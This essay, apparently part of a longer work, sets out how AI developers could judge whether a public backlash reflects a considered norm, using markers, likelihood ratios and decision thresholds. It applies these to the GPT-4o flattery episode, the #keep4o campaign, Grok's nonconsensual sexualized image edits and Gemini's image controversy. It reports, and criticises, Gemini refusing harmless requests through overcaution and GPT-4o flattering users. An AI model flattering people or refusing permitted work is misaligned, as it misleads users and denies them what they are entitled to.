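A hard case can help distinguish a dogmatic person from a thoughtful one. Suppose someone who believes a chatbot must always tell the whole truth is asked about a user with dementia who wants to know every evening when her late husband will be home. A dogmatist will say the chatbot must tell her each time that he has died. Another person might make an exception because she can't retain the truth and will only grieve again. A test that mechanically matches answers to stated principles would count that exception as inconsistent. But the exception is better evidence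 of a considered norm than the dogmatist's perfect consistency, provided the person would make it for other users in her condition too.

### What an inconsistency shows

When someone's verdict conflicts with a principle they stated earlier, the company should ask them about the conflict before counting it against them. They may have misread the first survey or learned something since. Asking also lets them revise either the principle or the verdict, as in reflective equilibrium, and discussing it with others may help. But people can give reasons for a view they don't hold. "Lifting the Veil of Morality" reports an experiment that used a magic trick to reverse some of the participants' survey answers, and many of them then defended the reversed positions. The company should therefore test a person's explanation on a new case.

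Conflict between what people say and what they do is even weaker evidence against a considered norm. People often break norms they hold, and a hypocrite's objection can still be correct. For example, a consultant who flatters clients all day may sincerely believe that chatbots shouldn't flatter anyone, and may understand the reasons better than most people do.

The result that most weakens the case for a considered norm is a verdict that flips when only the company or the political party changes. This is strong evidence that the people who switched are objecting to who did it or who benefits, and a developer could satisfy them without changing the behavior for anybody else. But it doesn't discredit everyone who joined the protest. In the example of the snubbed senators, up to 25% of Republicans would object regardless of the senator's party, and the company should find out who they are and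 ask them what they think it did wrong.

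## What to conclude when the markers disagree

A developer that checks all four markers will often find some present and others missing. No marker is necessary, because people can hold a considered norm even when any one of them is missing. None is sufficient either, because mere irritation can last for months out of habit, persist after a slanted briefing, be shared by people in every group, or happen to match an old principle.

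### Four mixed patterns

An objection can persist even though few people share it. Suppose a company lets customers build chatbots that imitate dead people. A year later, relatives who never agreed to this still object, but hardly anyone else does. The relatives may hold a considered norm that other people have had no reason to think about, or they may be continuing a family quarrel. The company would learn more by telling other people what happened and asking whether the relatives' complaint is justified than by waiting another year.

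An objection can also be broad but fade. If a chatbot starts recommending products from companies that pay its developer, for example, heavy users, occasional users and people who have never tried it might all object in the first week but have nearly stopped complaining six months later. They may have decided that the recommendations are harmless, or they may have resigned themselves to them.

Research on consumer boycotts suggests that many people who become less willing to boycott a company also judge its conduct less harshly, but many others do not. In *Vanishing Boycott Impetus*, Lasarov, Hoffmann and Orth (2021) compared people's willingness to boycott a company, and their judgment of its conduct, at two points in time. In studies of a streaming service, an online retailer and a ride-hailing company, 42%, 15% and 19% of participants became less willing to boycott but judged the conduct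 at least as harshly as before. They made up between 23% and 60% of the people whose willingness had declined. The figures are rough, since the streaming study lasted only two weeks and the other two relied on people's memories of how they had felt months earlier.

People may also endorse an objection that is inconsistent with what they said before. For example, some users might agree in January that adults should be free to take risks with their own health, then object in June when a chatbot helps a healthy adult plan a ten-day fast. They might stand by that objection after hearing from a doctor, the company and the person who wanted the plan. They may have realized that their January principle was too broad, or they may just find fasting distasteful. The company could ask whether they would also object to a chatbot helping someone plan a dangerous solo climb. If they wouldn't, distaste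 is the more likely explanation.

Finally, people can drop an objection that fits their principles once they learn the drawbacks of getting what they want. Users might say that an AI should always show its sources, then object a year later when a chatbot stops doing so. If they learn that restoring the sources would double the wait for an answer, most might tell the company not to bother. They may have liked the principle only while they saw no drawback to it, or they may still think the company is wrong but care more about speed. In the second case, the company could satisfy them by showing sources on request, so that only people who ask for them wait longer.

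### Combining the markers

Doctors can use likelihood ratios to combine a patient's conflicting test results, and the same method can also be used for conflicting markers in a backlash. A marker's likelihood ratio is the probability of its result if the objection expresses a considered norm, divided by the probability of that result if the objection is a passing irritation. A ratio above 1 favors a considered norm, and a ratio below 1 favors a passing irritation.

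Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, show how this works for glaucoma, an eye disease. A patient starts with a 2.5% chance of having it. High eye pressure has a ratio of 6.25, and a damaged optic disc and an abnormal scan have ratios of 20 each. Together they raise the chance to 98.7%, although the scan alone would have raised it to only about 38%. The method multiplies odds, so the doctor has to convert probabilities into odds and back:

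final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Every number in the following table is illustrative.

| Marker | Considered norms that show it | Passing irritations that show it | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.33 |
| Endorsement on reflection | 75% | 25% | 3 | 0.33 |
| Cross-group agreement | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.47 |
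| Consistency with earlier principles | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |

If one backlash in four expresses a considered norm, the starting odds are 1 to 3. When all four markers are present, the odds become 1/3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 1.5, which is 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. No single marker accounts for most of that increase. On the rough scale that Parikh and colleagues give for medical tests, a ratio between 2 and 5 counts as only a small increase.

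The same illustrative ratios can be applied to the mixed patterns, using only the two markers that each pattern mentions.

| Pattern | Odds | Probability of a considered norm |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting but narrow | 1/3 × 2 × 0.47 | 24% |
| Broad but fading | 1/3 × 4 × 0.33 | 31% |
| Endorsed but inconsistent | 1/3 × 3 × 0.67 | 40% |
| Consistent but dropped once costs are known | 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.33 | 14% |

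When an objection is lasting but narrow, the two markers nearly cancel out, and the probability that it expresses a considered norm stays close to the initial 25%. But the table probably gives the bereaved relatives' objection too little weight. People rarely notice a harm that falls on a few others, so even a considered norm against it will seldom win agreement across groups. If only 30% of such norms do, the ratio for missing agreement rises from 0.47 to 0.82, and the probability for the relatives' objection becomes 35%. A developer therefore needs different ratios for different kinds of complaint.

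Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the markers are independent, meaning that among considered norms, the presence of one marker doesn't make another more likely, and the same is true among irritations. Medical tests often violate this assumption. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second detects the disease more often in patients the first has already flagged.

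The markers probably overlap in the same way. Someone who has defended an objection in front of a discussion group is likely to repeat it six months later, whether or not it was any good, and may also have brought their principles into line with it. If persistence and consistency only repeat what reflection already showed, they add no evidence, so their ratios become 1. The odds are then 1/3 × 3 × 4, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. People easily miss this kind of overlap. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people counted correlated information twice, and it gives the retelling of stories in the news as a prime example.

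### What it would take to measure the ratios

Nobody has measured these ratios for AI backlashes. To do so, a researcher would need a large set of past backlashes, with each marker recorded before the outcome of the dispute was known. They would also need a separate way to establish which objections expressed considered norms. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes the same requirement in medicine, where checking whether repeated tests are independent requires many cases and a "gold standard" test that reveals the truth.

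Existing collections of AI disputes are far from adequate for telling whether a backlash expresses a considered norm. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) searched records of AI incidents for "public outcry", which includes petitions, walkouts and social media backlash, whether considered or not. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 disputes in detail, but left out general online discussion, where most chatbot backlashes begin, because it made no concrete demand of anyone in particular.

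The hardest part of testing the markers is establishing independently which backlashes express considered norms. Using a deliberative poll would be circular, since endorsement on reflection is one of the markers under test. Interviewers who work for neither side could instead spend several sessions with a sample of objectors a year later, correcting their mistakes and asking them about new cases. That would be expensive, and researchers would need to do it for many backlashes. If they studied ten considered norms and ten irritations and found that the norms persisted twice as often, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would be roughly 0.9 to 4.5, so persistence might not help tell the two apart. With fifty of each, the interval would be about 1.4 to 2.9.

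Until then, the calculation mainly helps a developer see which assumptions matter. Parikh and colleagues recommend repeating it with other sensible starting probabilities. If only one backlash in ten expresses a considered norm, the 80% in the example falls to 57%.

### How much evidence is enough to act

A developer doesn't have to be sure that an objection expresses a considered norm before changing anything. How sure it should be depends on how bad it would be to act on an objection that doesn't express one, compared with ignoring an objection that does.

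Let p be the probability that the objection expresses a considered norm. If the company revises the behavior, it makes a mistake only if the objection was a passing irritation, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × R, where R is the cost of a wrong revision. If it keeps the behavior, it makes a mistake only if the norm was considered, so the expected cost is p × K, where K is the cost of wrongly keeping it. Revising is the better choice when (1 − p) × R is less than p × K, which rearranges to:

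p > R / (R + K)

If wrongly revising the behavior does 1 unit of harm and wrongly keeping it does 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. These values are also illustrative, and they should include harm to everyone affected, not just to the company. The rule also assumes that the company ought to respect a considered norm, so K, the harm of wrongly keeping the behavior, should be lower when the company has good reason to think the norm is mistaken.

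The formula comes from medicine. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the losses. A developer would make this mistake if it concluded that an objection was a considered one because the alleged harm was so serious, and then raised K for the same reason.

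In the running example, the starting probability of 25% is above the 20% threshold, so the company should revise at once and use the markers to decide whether to keep the revision. Of the four mixed patterns, only the one in which people dropped their objection once they knew the trade-offs brings the probability below 20%.

Severe harm lowers the threshold much further. If wrongly keeping the behavior would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly revising it, the threshold is 1%, and no plausible delay to gather more evidence is worthwhile. Pauker and Kassirer make this point with two thresholds. A doctor should treat without further tests above the higher one, do nothing below the lower one, and test only in between, because testing has its own drawbacks.

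For a developer, the main drawback of testing is the time it takes. Measuring persistence takes about six months. Among deliberative processes whose preparation time the OECD could establish, 98% needed at least five weeks to prepare and 48% needed twelve or more, and the meetings were spread over 6.6 weeks on average. A chatbot that encourages people to stop taking their medication could hurt many of them before a panel had met. The company can check conversation logs much sooner, and if the logs confirm the harm, it should act even if nobody has complained.

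A change that is easy to undo needs less evidence because R is smaller. If reversibility lowers R from 1 to 0.25, the threshold falls from 20% to about 6%. *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta removed code for a face-recognition system from its smart glasses app one day after *Wired* revealed it. The system wasn't active, so no user lost anything. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic retreated from a policy that had quietly hampered researchers who used Claude Fable 5 to build competing models. A rule about who may do what with a model is usually easier to restore than a model that people have grown attached to and lost.

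But a threshold of 6% would make a company react to almost every complaint, and each reversal annoys someone. OpenAI easily changed how often ChatGPT used people's names, but the changes still left users unhappy twice. R should therefore include the downside of having to change back. The public also has less reason to trust a concession that is easy to reverse. Meta, for example, could restore its code as easily as it removed it.

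### How each side can game the markers

Once a company announces that it will use the markers, both sides have a reason to produce the results they want.

| Marker | What a company can do | What campaigners can do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Wait for anger to fade and treat silence as acceptance | Schedule renewed protests |
| Endorsement on reflection | Choose a friendly panel, or present only the drawbacks of changing | Coach supporters to give rehearsed answers |
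| Cross-group agreement | Draw the groups so that one of them rejects the objection | Recruit a token opponent, such as one publisher who sides with the illustrators |
| Consistency with earlier principles | Pick an old survey question that makes objectors look inconsistent | Cite a principle after the fact |

Waiting is tempting because it usually works commercially, but shoppers who come back may still disapprove, as the boycott studies found. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) describes research on more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020, in which store visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks of bad publicity about a retailer's social or environmental conduct. Danye Wang, one of the researchers, suggests that riding out the protest may be the most effective response, though Target is an exception.

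A company can also weaken a backlash before it begins. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) quotes an internal Meta memo that proposed launching the face-recognition feature while likely critics "would have their resources focused on other concerns". Meta planned to release it first to people attending a conference for the blind, according to Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*. Blind people may have an excellent reason to want help recognizing faces, but a survey of the first users would have reached the group with the most to gain and missed the strangers whose faces the glasses would identify.

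The organizer of a panel can steer it, much as the sponsor of a deliberative poll can. In *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, Saintraint (2026) uses Irish citizens' assemblies to argue that researchers should examine who governs a panel as well as how well its members deliberate. For example, a company could hold a courteous, well-informed discussion of whether its chatbot should flatter people a little or a lot without letting anyone propose that it stop.

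Campaigners' tricks can be hard to tell from honest behavior. Pi and colleagues found that people blocked on one line of complaint often reframe it to open another. In Idaho, officials cut disabled people's care budgets using a formula they said was a trade secret. The plaintiffs couldn't examine it, so they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. The state's secrecy had left them little choice but to argue this way, though a rater might say that they had cited a new principle after the fact.

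The best safeguard is to fix the tests in advance. Before releasing a product, a company can write down which groups it will survey, when, with what questions, and what result would make it change course. It can't predict every backlash, so it will have to fill in the description of the disputed behavior later, and critics should agree to the wording. It should count only principles that people recorded before the dispute. Surveying a random sample within each group keeps out fake accounts and makes a token opponent useless. Interviewing people on dates that campaigners don't know makes a scheduled protest less useful.

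Outsiders should run the tests, but hiring them isn't enough. Parry found that some professionals who run citizens' panels feel constrained because a client has commissioned them. It helps if one body pays, another draws the sample and a third approves the briefing. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, a study of a permanent citizens' panel in German-speaking Belgium, found that separating powers in this way can reduce the risk of capture by powerful groups. It also found that scant media coverage made the panel more vulnerable. Companies should therefore publish the plan before the test and the full results afterward.

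### Does a developer have standing to grade public anger?

Even an honest test may seem presumptuous, because a company that the public accuses of doing wrong is measuring whether its accusers really mean it, which no court would let a defendant do.

Srinivasan's account of anger explains part of what is offensive here. She imagines an unfaithful lover who tells their partner not to be angry because anger will only lead to more cheating. The lover commits a second wrong by refusing to discuss whether the anger is justified. A company that tells users their objection will probably fade by October does something similar. Paytas (2022) replies to Srinivasan in *Aptness Isn't Enough* that people ought to give up anger even when it accurately identifies a wrong. But that advice is for the angry person and doesn't excuse the company from saying whether it did wrong.

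*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) raises a separate objection about authority. It argues that law is legitimate because a political community writes it, whereas AI companies make rules for a public that doesn't recognize their right to do so. Above some threshold of importance, the paper would require models to follow rules that a public body adopts openly, publishes with its reasons and renews through public procedures. On this view, a company that improved its four markers would still lack the authority to make these rules.

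The usual reply is that a company judges the anger however it responds. Ignoring a backlash gives it no weight, and giving in immediately gives it full weight. Saying nothing doesn't avoid the problem. Strategic Management Society's *For big brands, there's no such thing as neutral* reports that companies' silence during a 2020 protest against racism could itself provoke a backlash. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does corporate silence backfire?* adds that companies that spoke up only under pressure angered both their critics and people who had been content with their silence. Those findings concern public statements, but a company that leaves a chatbot unchanged has also made a choice. Without explicit tests, it will probably judge the backlash by the volume of posts or the effect on revenue, which are worse guides.

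This reply is right that somebody has to grade the objection, but it doesn't follow that the company should do so alone. The threshold for acting depends on R and K, which are moral judgments about how bad it is to wrong people or to inconvenience them. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that even scientists can't avoid such judgments, because how sure they need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. A company's engineers may be well placed to estimate what a revision would do to its model, but they have no special insight into how much a lonely user's distress matters compared with a faster answer. The company also has an obvious interest in the result. A regulator or a public panel could set the values of R and K, at least for serious harms, and the company would then have to show that it had applied them.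 The company would still owe the people who objected a response to what they said, even if it thinks they are wrong.

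## The markers applied to recorded AI backlashes

No company or researcher has run all four tests on an AI backlash while it was happening. For the best-documented cases, posts, company statements, laws and a few studies provide some of the evidence. If nobody collected the evidence for a marker, it has to count as unknown, not absent, because missing evidence shouldn't change the probability in either direction.

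A backlash can also contain several objections, since people who post under the same hashtag may want different things. One demand can score well on the markers while another scores poorly, so each demand needs its own score.

### The objection to flattery, April 2025

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, so its critics had no reason to keep objecting. Nobody later asked the people who posted screenshots that weekend whether they still thought the behavior was wrong, or presented them with the facts and the opposing case. We therefore don't know whether their objection persisted or whether they would endorse it on reflection.

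There was some agreement among parties with different stakes in the update. OpenAI stood to gain from it, since testers had returned more often to the flattering version, yet the company called the launch wrong. OpenAI was under heavy criticism and had other reasons to say that, but some of its own staff had complained about the flattery before the public saw it. The users who sought out affirmation did not object.

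Consistency with earlier principles is the strongest marker here. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the update. Distrust of flatterers is also very old, and Plutarch wrote an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend. These records don't come from the people who protested, so they are weaker evidence of consistency than a panel survey following the same people over time. The objection still probably expressed a considered norm, at least among people who thought the flattery was dangerous. Those who only found it tedious may have been briefly irritated.

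### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. Only subscribers regained access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did not reverse that decision.

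For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original X posts with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, from between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting first peaked in August, when OpenAI removed and restored the model. It rose again around later changes and reached its highest level around the model's retirement in February, then gradually declined.

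This is unusually good evidence that a campaign persisted. An objection that dies down and returns whenever the company acts looks more like a standing complaint than a mood. But the figures count posts, not people. An average of nearly ten posts per account could mean that a core of users kept objecting for eight months, or that each company decision brought in new people who posted heavily and then left. Anyone with the data could find out by counting how many accounts posted in both August and February. About 11% of the posts that were clear enough to classify were mainly about the campaign itself, including its petitions, so organizers helped keep it going.

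### What the campaigners wanted

Wu used an AI model to classify each post by theme, reasons and demands. Of the 57,419 posts with enough content to classify, about 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A third of the reasons concerned users' rights or public value, and 41% concerned trust, the relationship with the model, or its style of conversation.

Each post could have up to two reasons, and 1,896 posts cited both rights and public value. If those posts are counted once, 10,558 posts cited rights, public value or both. That is 46% of the posts that gave any reason, but only 18% of all the posts Wu could classify.

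The sample contains only supporters' posts, since someone who was glad to see GPT-4o go would hardly have used the hashtag, and Wu left out replies, where people might have argued. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, coded the posts. In a trial on 200 posts, a human coder and the majority verdict of five AI models agreed fairly well on which posts cited public value (kappa 0.73) and less well on which cited rights (kappa 0.59). Wu had not yet run the same checks on the coding of demands. The exact percentages therefore deserve less trust than the broad pattern that many campaigners asked for more than the return of a model.

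| Demand | Posts | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions, respond and take responsibility | 12,748 | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42% |
| Stop rerouting and other changes to the model's behavior | 5,746 | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 5,463 | 20% |
| Give fair notice, time to adjust and an adequate substitute | 3,203 | 12% |

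Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 18.6% asked only for access to GPT-4o, 57.9% asked only for other things, and 23.5% asked for both. These categories overlap in meaning because, in February 2026, "let users choose" was often another way to ask for GPT-4o.

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read all 1,482 English posts in a sample from the first nine days. The posts came from just 381 accounts. About 13% described depending on the model for work, 27% an emotional attachment to it, and 6% both. One creative professional described losing a kind of business partner without warning. Another user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

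Lai also tested when a personal grievance turned into a claim about rights. Of the posts that explicitly complained of losing a choice, 30.6% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They were not detectably more likely to use the language of grief. This suggests that mourning the model and claiming a right to choose were distinct complaints, even if some people made both.

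The result is based on very few posts. Only 72 complained so explicitly of lost choice, and about 22 of those used rights language. Most of the 22 came from a group of 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed". Someone who writes "forced" is likely to write about consent as well, so part of the association may only reflect vocabulary.

### Grief after a personality update

People can be attached to a chatbot without that attachment amounting to a norm. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, the arrival of GPT-5 and the February 2023 removal of erotic roleplay from Replika, an AI companion app. They analyzed 54,861 posts across the two forums.

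Negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum and from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum. Users of both products described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts expressing this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, with terms like "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas cautions that these are words in posts rather than clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

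People can grieve without thinking that anyone has wronged them, so the study shows that the update hurt some users, but not that they held a considered norm against it. This evidence of hurt should matter more when a company estimates the harm of ignoring the protest. Thirty days is also too short to show whether the grief lasted.

### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many campaigners said the newer models had lost their empathy, which is a factual claim. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested it with 14 scripted conversations written by a clinical psychologist. The characters included someone with panic attacks, a lonely retiree and a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. The researchers ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models, and an AI judge scored each of the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

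| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models did not differ statistically significantly in empathy, but they did on the other two measures. GPT-4o was the most careful about giving advice but the worst at noticing danger. When the 17-year-old began to talk about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing a crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

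Keeman and Keeman's conclusion that users misdiagnosed what had changed is too strong. They tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's API, whereas many campaigners were comparing GPT-4o with larger models inside ChatGPT. All three models scored close to the top of the empathy scale, where real differences are hard to detect. No human expert checked the AI judge, and the first author founded the company that owns the scoring tool. The scripts also couldn't capture the familiar manner, built up over months of conversation, that many campaigners missed most.

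A reflection exercise should still present these facts to campaigners. Some would probably reconsider if they learned that the model they wanted back could be slow to notice a teenager in danger. Others might reply that this is a reason to keep it from teenagers. The finding would not weaken the demand for proper notice, since a company can owe people a warning before it withdraws a flawed product.

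### How many people still used it

OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said it had given later models more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm in response to the August feedback.

The 0.1% figure could still represent many people, and it may understate how many preferred GPT-4o. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that is half a million people. OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, so most of the users counted couldn't have chosen it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Some people who preferred GPT-4o may also have stopped using it once the system began switching them to other models during emotional conversations.

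People also rarely change a default, even when something better is available. Willison (2025) cited figures Sam Altman gave just after GPT-5 launched. The share of free users who each day used a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. Willison took this to show how few people had used the old menu to move on from GPT-4o. Similarly, few would later have used a menu to go back to it. But the figures also weaken the case for offering a choice of models, because a menu benefits only the few people who use it.

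Usage can't measure a norm in any case, since people who stopped using GPT-4o may still think OpenAI treated its users badly.

### Scoring the two demands separately

The demand to keep this particular model does fairly well on persistence, since the campaign lasted for months, although nobody has tracked individual campaigners over that time. It does poorly on the other markers. Support came from people who would lose something if the model were withdrawn. Those who used it for work and those who loved it had different reasons, but they shared that stake, as did campaigners in all 38 languages, so their agreement can't rule out self-interest. On the other side, Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

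No organizer presented the campaigners with the facts and trade-offs, so it is unknown whether they would have held the same view after considering them. The six months after the restoration partly made up for this, because subscribers could use GPT-4o and its successors side by side. Those who still preferred GPT-4o had at least compared the models, though they had also had six more months to grow attached to it.

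Hardly anyone can have held the principle before 2025 that a company must keep a chatbot running indefinitely. A few campaigners may hold that norm now, but for most of them the demand looks more like a lasting wish, which is neither a considered norm nor a passing irritation. A company might still have good reason to grant such a wish, but the reason would be kindness or the harm that refusing would cause.

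The demand for notice and choice meets the markers better. It resurfaced in November 2026, when users protested the retirement of GPT-5.6. It also fits an older practice. Wu cites research on software interfaces that recommends first marking a feature as outdated, then giving timely warnings and pointing to alternatives before removing it. OpenAI accepted part of the demand by promising to be clear about "what's changing and when". Because that promise makes the company's work harder, it is better evidence of a considered norm than more posts from people who would benefit, though it was also good public relations.

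OpenAI's two removals of GPT-4o provide a natural test of what people were demanding. The first came with almost no warning and the second, in February, with two weeks' notice. If lack of notice had been the main complaint, the February protest should have been smaller, but it was larger. Campaigners may mainly have wanted the model, or they may have thought two weeks was too little, especially since OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until 3 April. The protest may also have been larger because the February removal was final.

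The August restoration allows the other test because free users did not get the model back. Subscribers who were stating a norm about choice should have kept objecting on behalf of free users. Researchers could look for this in posts from the following weeks.

Notice before a model is retired is probably a considered norm, because it requires little of a company, helps users of every kind, and takes nothing from people who are glad to see the model go. A right to choose any past model is more doubtful, because it uses computing power that could serve other people and keeps the model's faults in use along with the qualities people liked.

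### Whether the April objection conflicts with the campaign

In April 2025 users protested that GPT-4o flattered people. Within a year, others were protesting OpenAI's decision to withdraw it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing for Fortune, noted that fans were fighting to keep a model that critics had once found almost sycophantic. These protests don't necessarily show that the public is unsure what it wants.

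The evidence doesn't show that individual users were inconsistent. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so nobody was campaigning for that exact version, although the versions before and after it were flattering too. Nor has anyone shown that the same people took part in both protests. Wu's posts don't show whether they did, because they begin in August 2025 and carry a hashtag that only one side would use. If different people protested each time, then users disagreed with each other, and no individual had to be inconsistent.

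Someone who did join both protests could consistently believe that a chatbot shouldn't praise foolish plans and that a company shouldn't withdraw a familiar product overnight. They could also want warmth without contradicting the April objection, since a chatbot can be kind to a user while telling them their plan is bad. A developer could test what campaigners wanted by offering them a version that is as warm as GPT-4o but more candid. Those who accept it wanted warmth, those who reject it because it disagrees with them wanted flattery, and those who reject it because it isn't Rui wanted the model itself.

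The real conflict between the two protests is over choice. If the April norm was that companies shouldn't flatter *anyone*, it rules out offering flattery even as an option. A user who chooses a flattering companion is using the freedom that some campaigners demanded, but is also the kind of person the April objectors were most worried about. Measuring either protest better won't resolve this conflict. People would have to decide how far an adult's choice should override concern for their welfare, and researchers could ask them that in a deliberative poll.

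### Grok's sexualized images, January 2026

At the end of December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women without their consent to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Some of the pictures were of children. Reuters watched public requests for ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, at least 21 of which fully succeeded. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

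The objectors were very different from the #keep4o campaigners. They included many women who had never asked Grok for anything, child-protection groups, and politicians from rival parties. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the weekend of 10 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January.

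On 9 January, X made its first substantial change, limiting image generation in its public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office responded that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Charging for the feature did nothing for a woman whose picture a subscriber could still alter, though it might have been a sensible response to complaints about clutter. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, and that it would block the generation of such images where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the change still obtained sexualized images of people, even when they said the person had not consented.

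Earlier principles do more to settle this case than any of the others. England and Wales made it a crime in 2015 to share private sexual images without consent in order to cause distress, and extended the law to sharing faked images in January 2024. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2. These laws are specific and predate the news of Grok's bikini pictures.

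These laws are also some evidence of endorsement on reflection. Legislators held hearings on the American law and voted for it after civil-liberties groups warned that it could lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The vote is evidence of what legislators will stand by and doesn't replace a survey of the public, but the other cases lack even this evidence.

The same objection had appeared in January 2024, when faked sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. Nobody has traced individual objectors from one episode to the other. Leibo and colleagues' view of norms rests on repeated public disapproval rather than private belief, so the repetition is the relevant evidence under that view.

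Whether people with different stakes agreed is harder to judge than the list of governments suggests. Indonesia bans pornography in general, so its government would have had grounds to object even if the women had consented. Its communications minister also condemned the lack of consent. In Britain, the complaint was mainly about consent. A researcher could separate the two norms by asking people whether they would still object if the woman had approved the edit. The people making the pictures had the most to lose, and nobody seems to have surveyed them. Musk, who had his own stake, accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship.

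Even with these gaps, the backlash very probably expresses a considered norm. A developer wouldn't have needed the markers to decide to stop the edits. The harm to the people in the pictures was severe and easy to verify, and stopping the edits took very little away from other users, so even a small probability that the backlash expressed a considered norm would have justified acting on the first day.

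### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

In the Google case two years earlier, people objected to different things, although the backlash looks like broad agreement. In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini. Within three weeks, users were posting pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American founders who weren't white. Others complained that Gemini refused to draw a white couple but would draw couples of other races. On 22 February, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

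Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become overcautious over time and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people in August, starting with paying users. Everyone had lost the feature for six months, including the many users who had no interest in making images of German soldiers.

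Conservatives tended to see hostility to white people. Other critics thought it was grotesque to show people of color serving a regime that had persecuted them, or worried that cheerfully diverse pictures would hide how much racism there had been. Many people on all sides thought that pictures of the past should be accurate. If pollsters had asked "Was Google wrong?", they would have found agreement among people who were applying different principles and would have disagreed about the next case.

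Researchers could help separate the two motives by changing one detail and asking the same people about a chatbot that draws white warriors when a user requests a picture of the Zulu army. People who object to both this picture and the one of the founders are probably applying a principle about accuracy, while those who object to only one are more likely to be defending a group.

The demand for accuracy is plausibly a considered norm. It matches what people already expected of textbooks and documentaries, and people on both sides of politics support it. This judgment is tentative because nobody has measured how support varies with people's stake in the issue, or asked the critics to reflect on their view. Google removed the behavior, so it is unknown whether the objection would have persisted.

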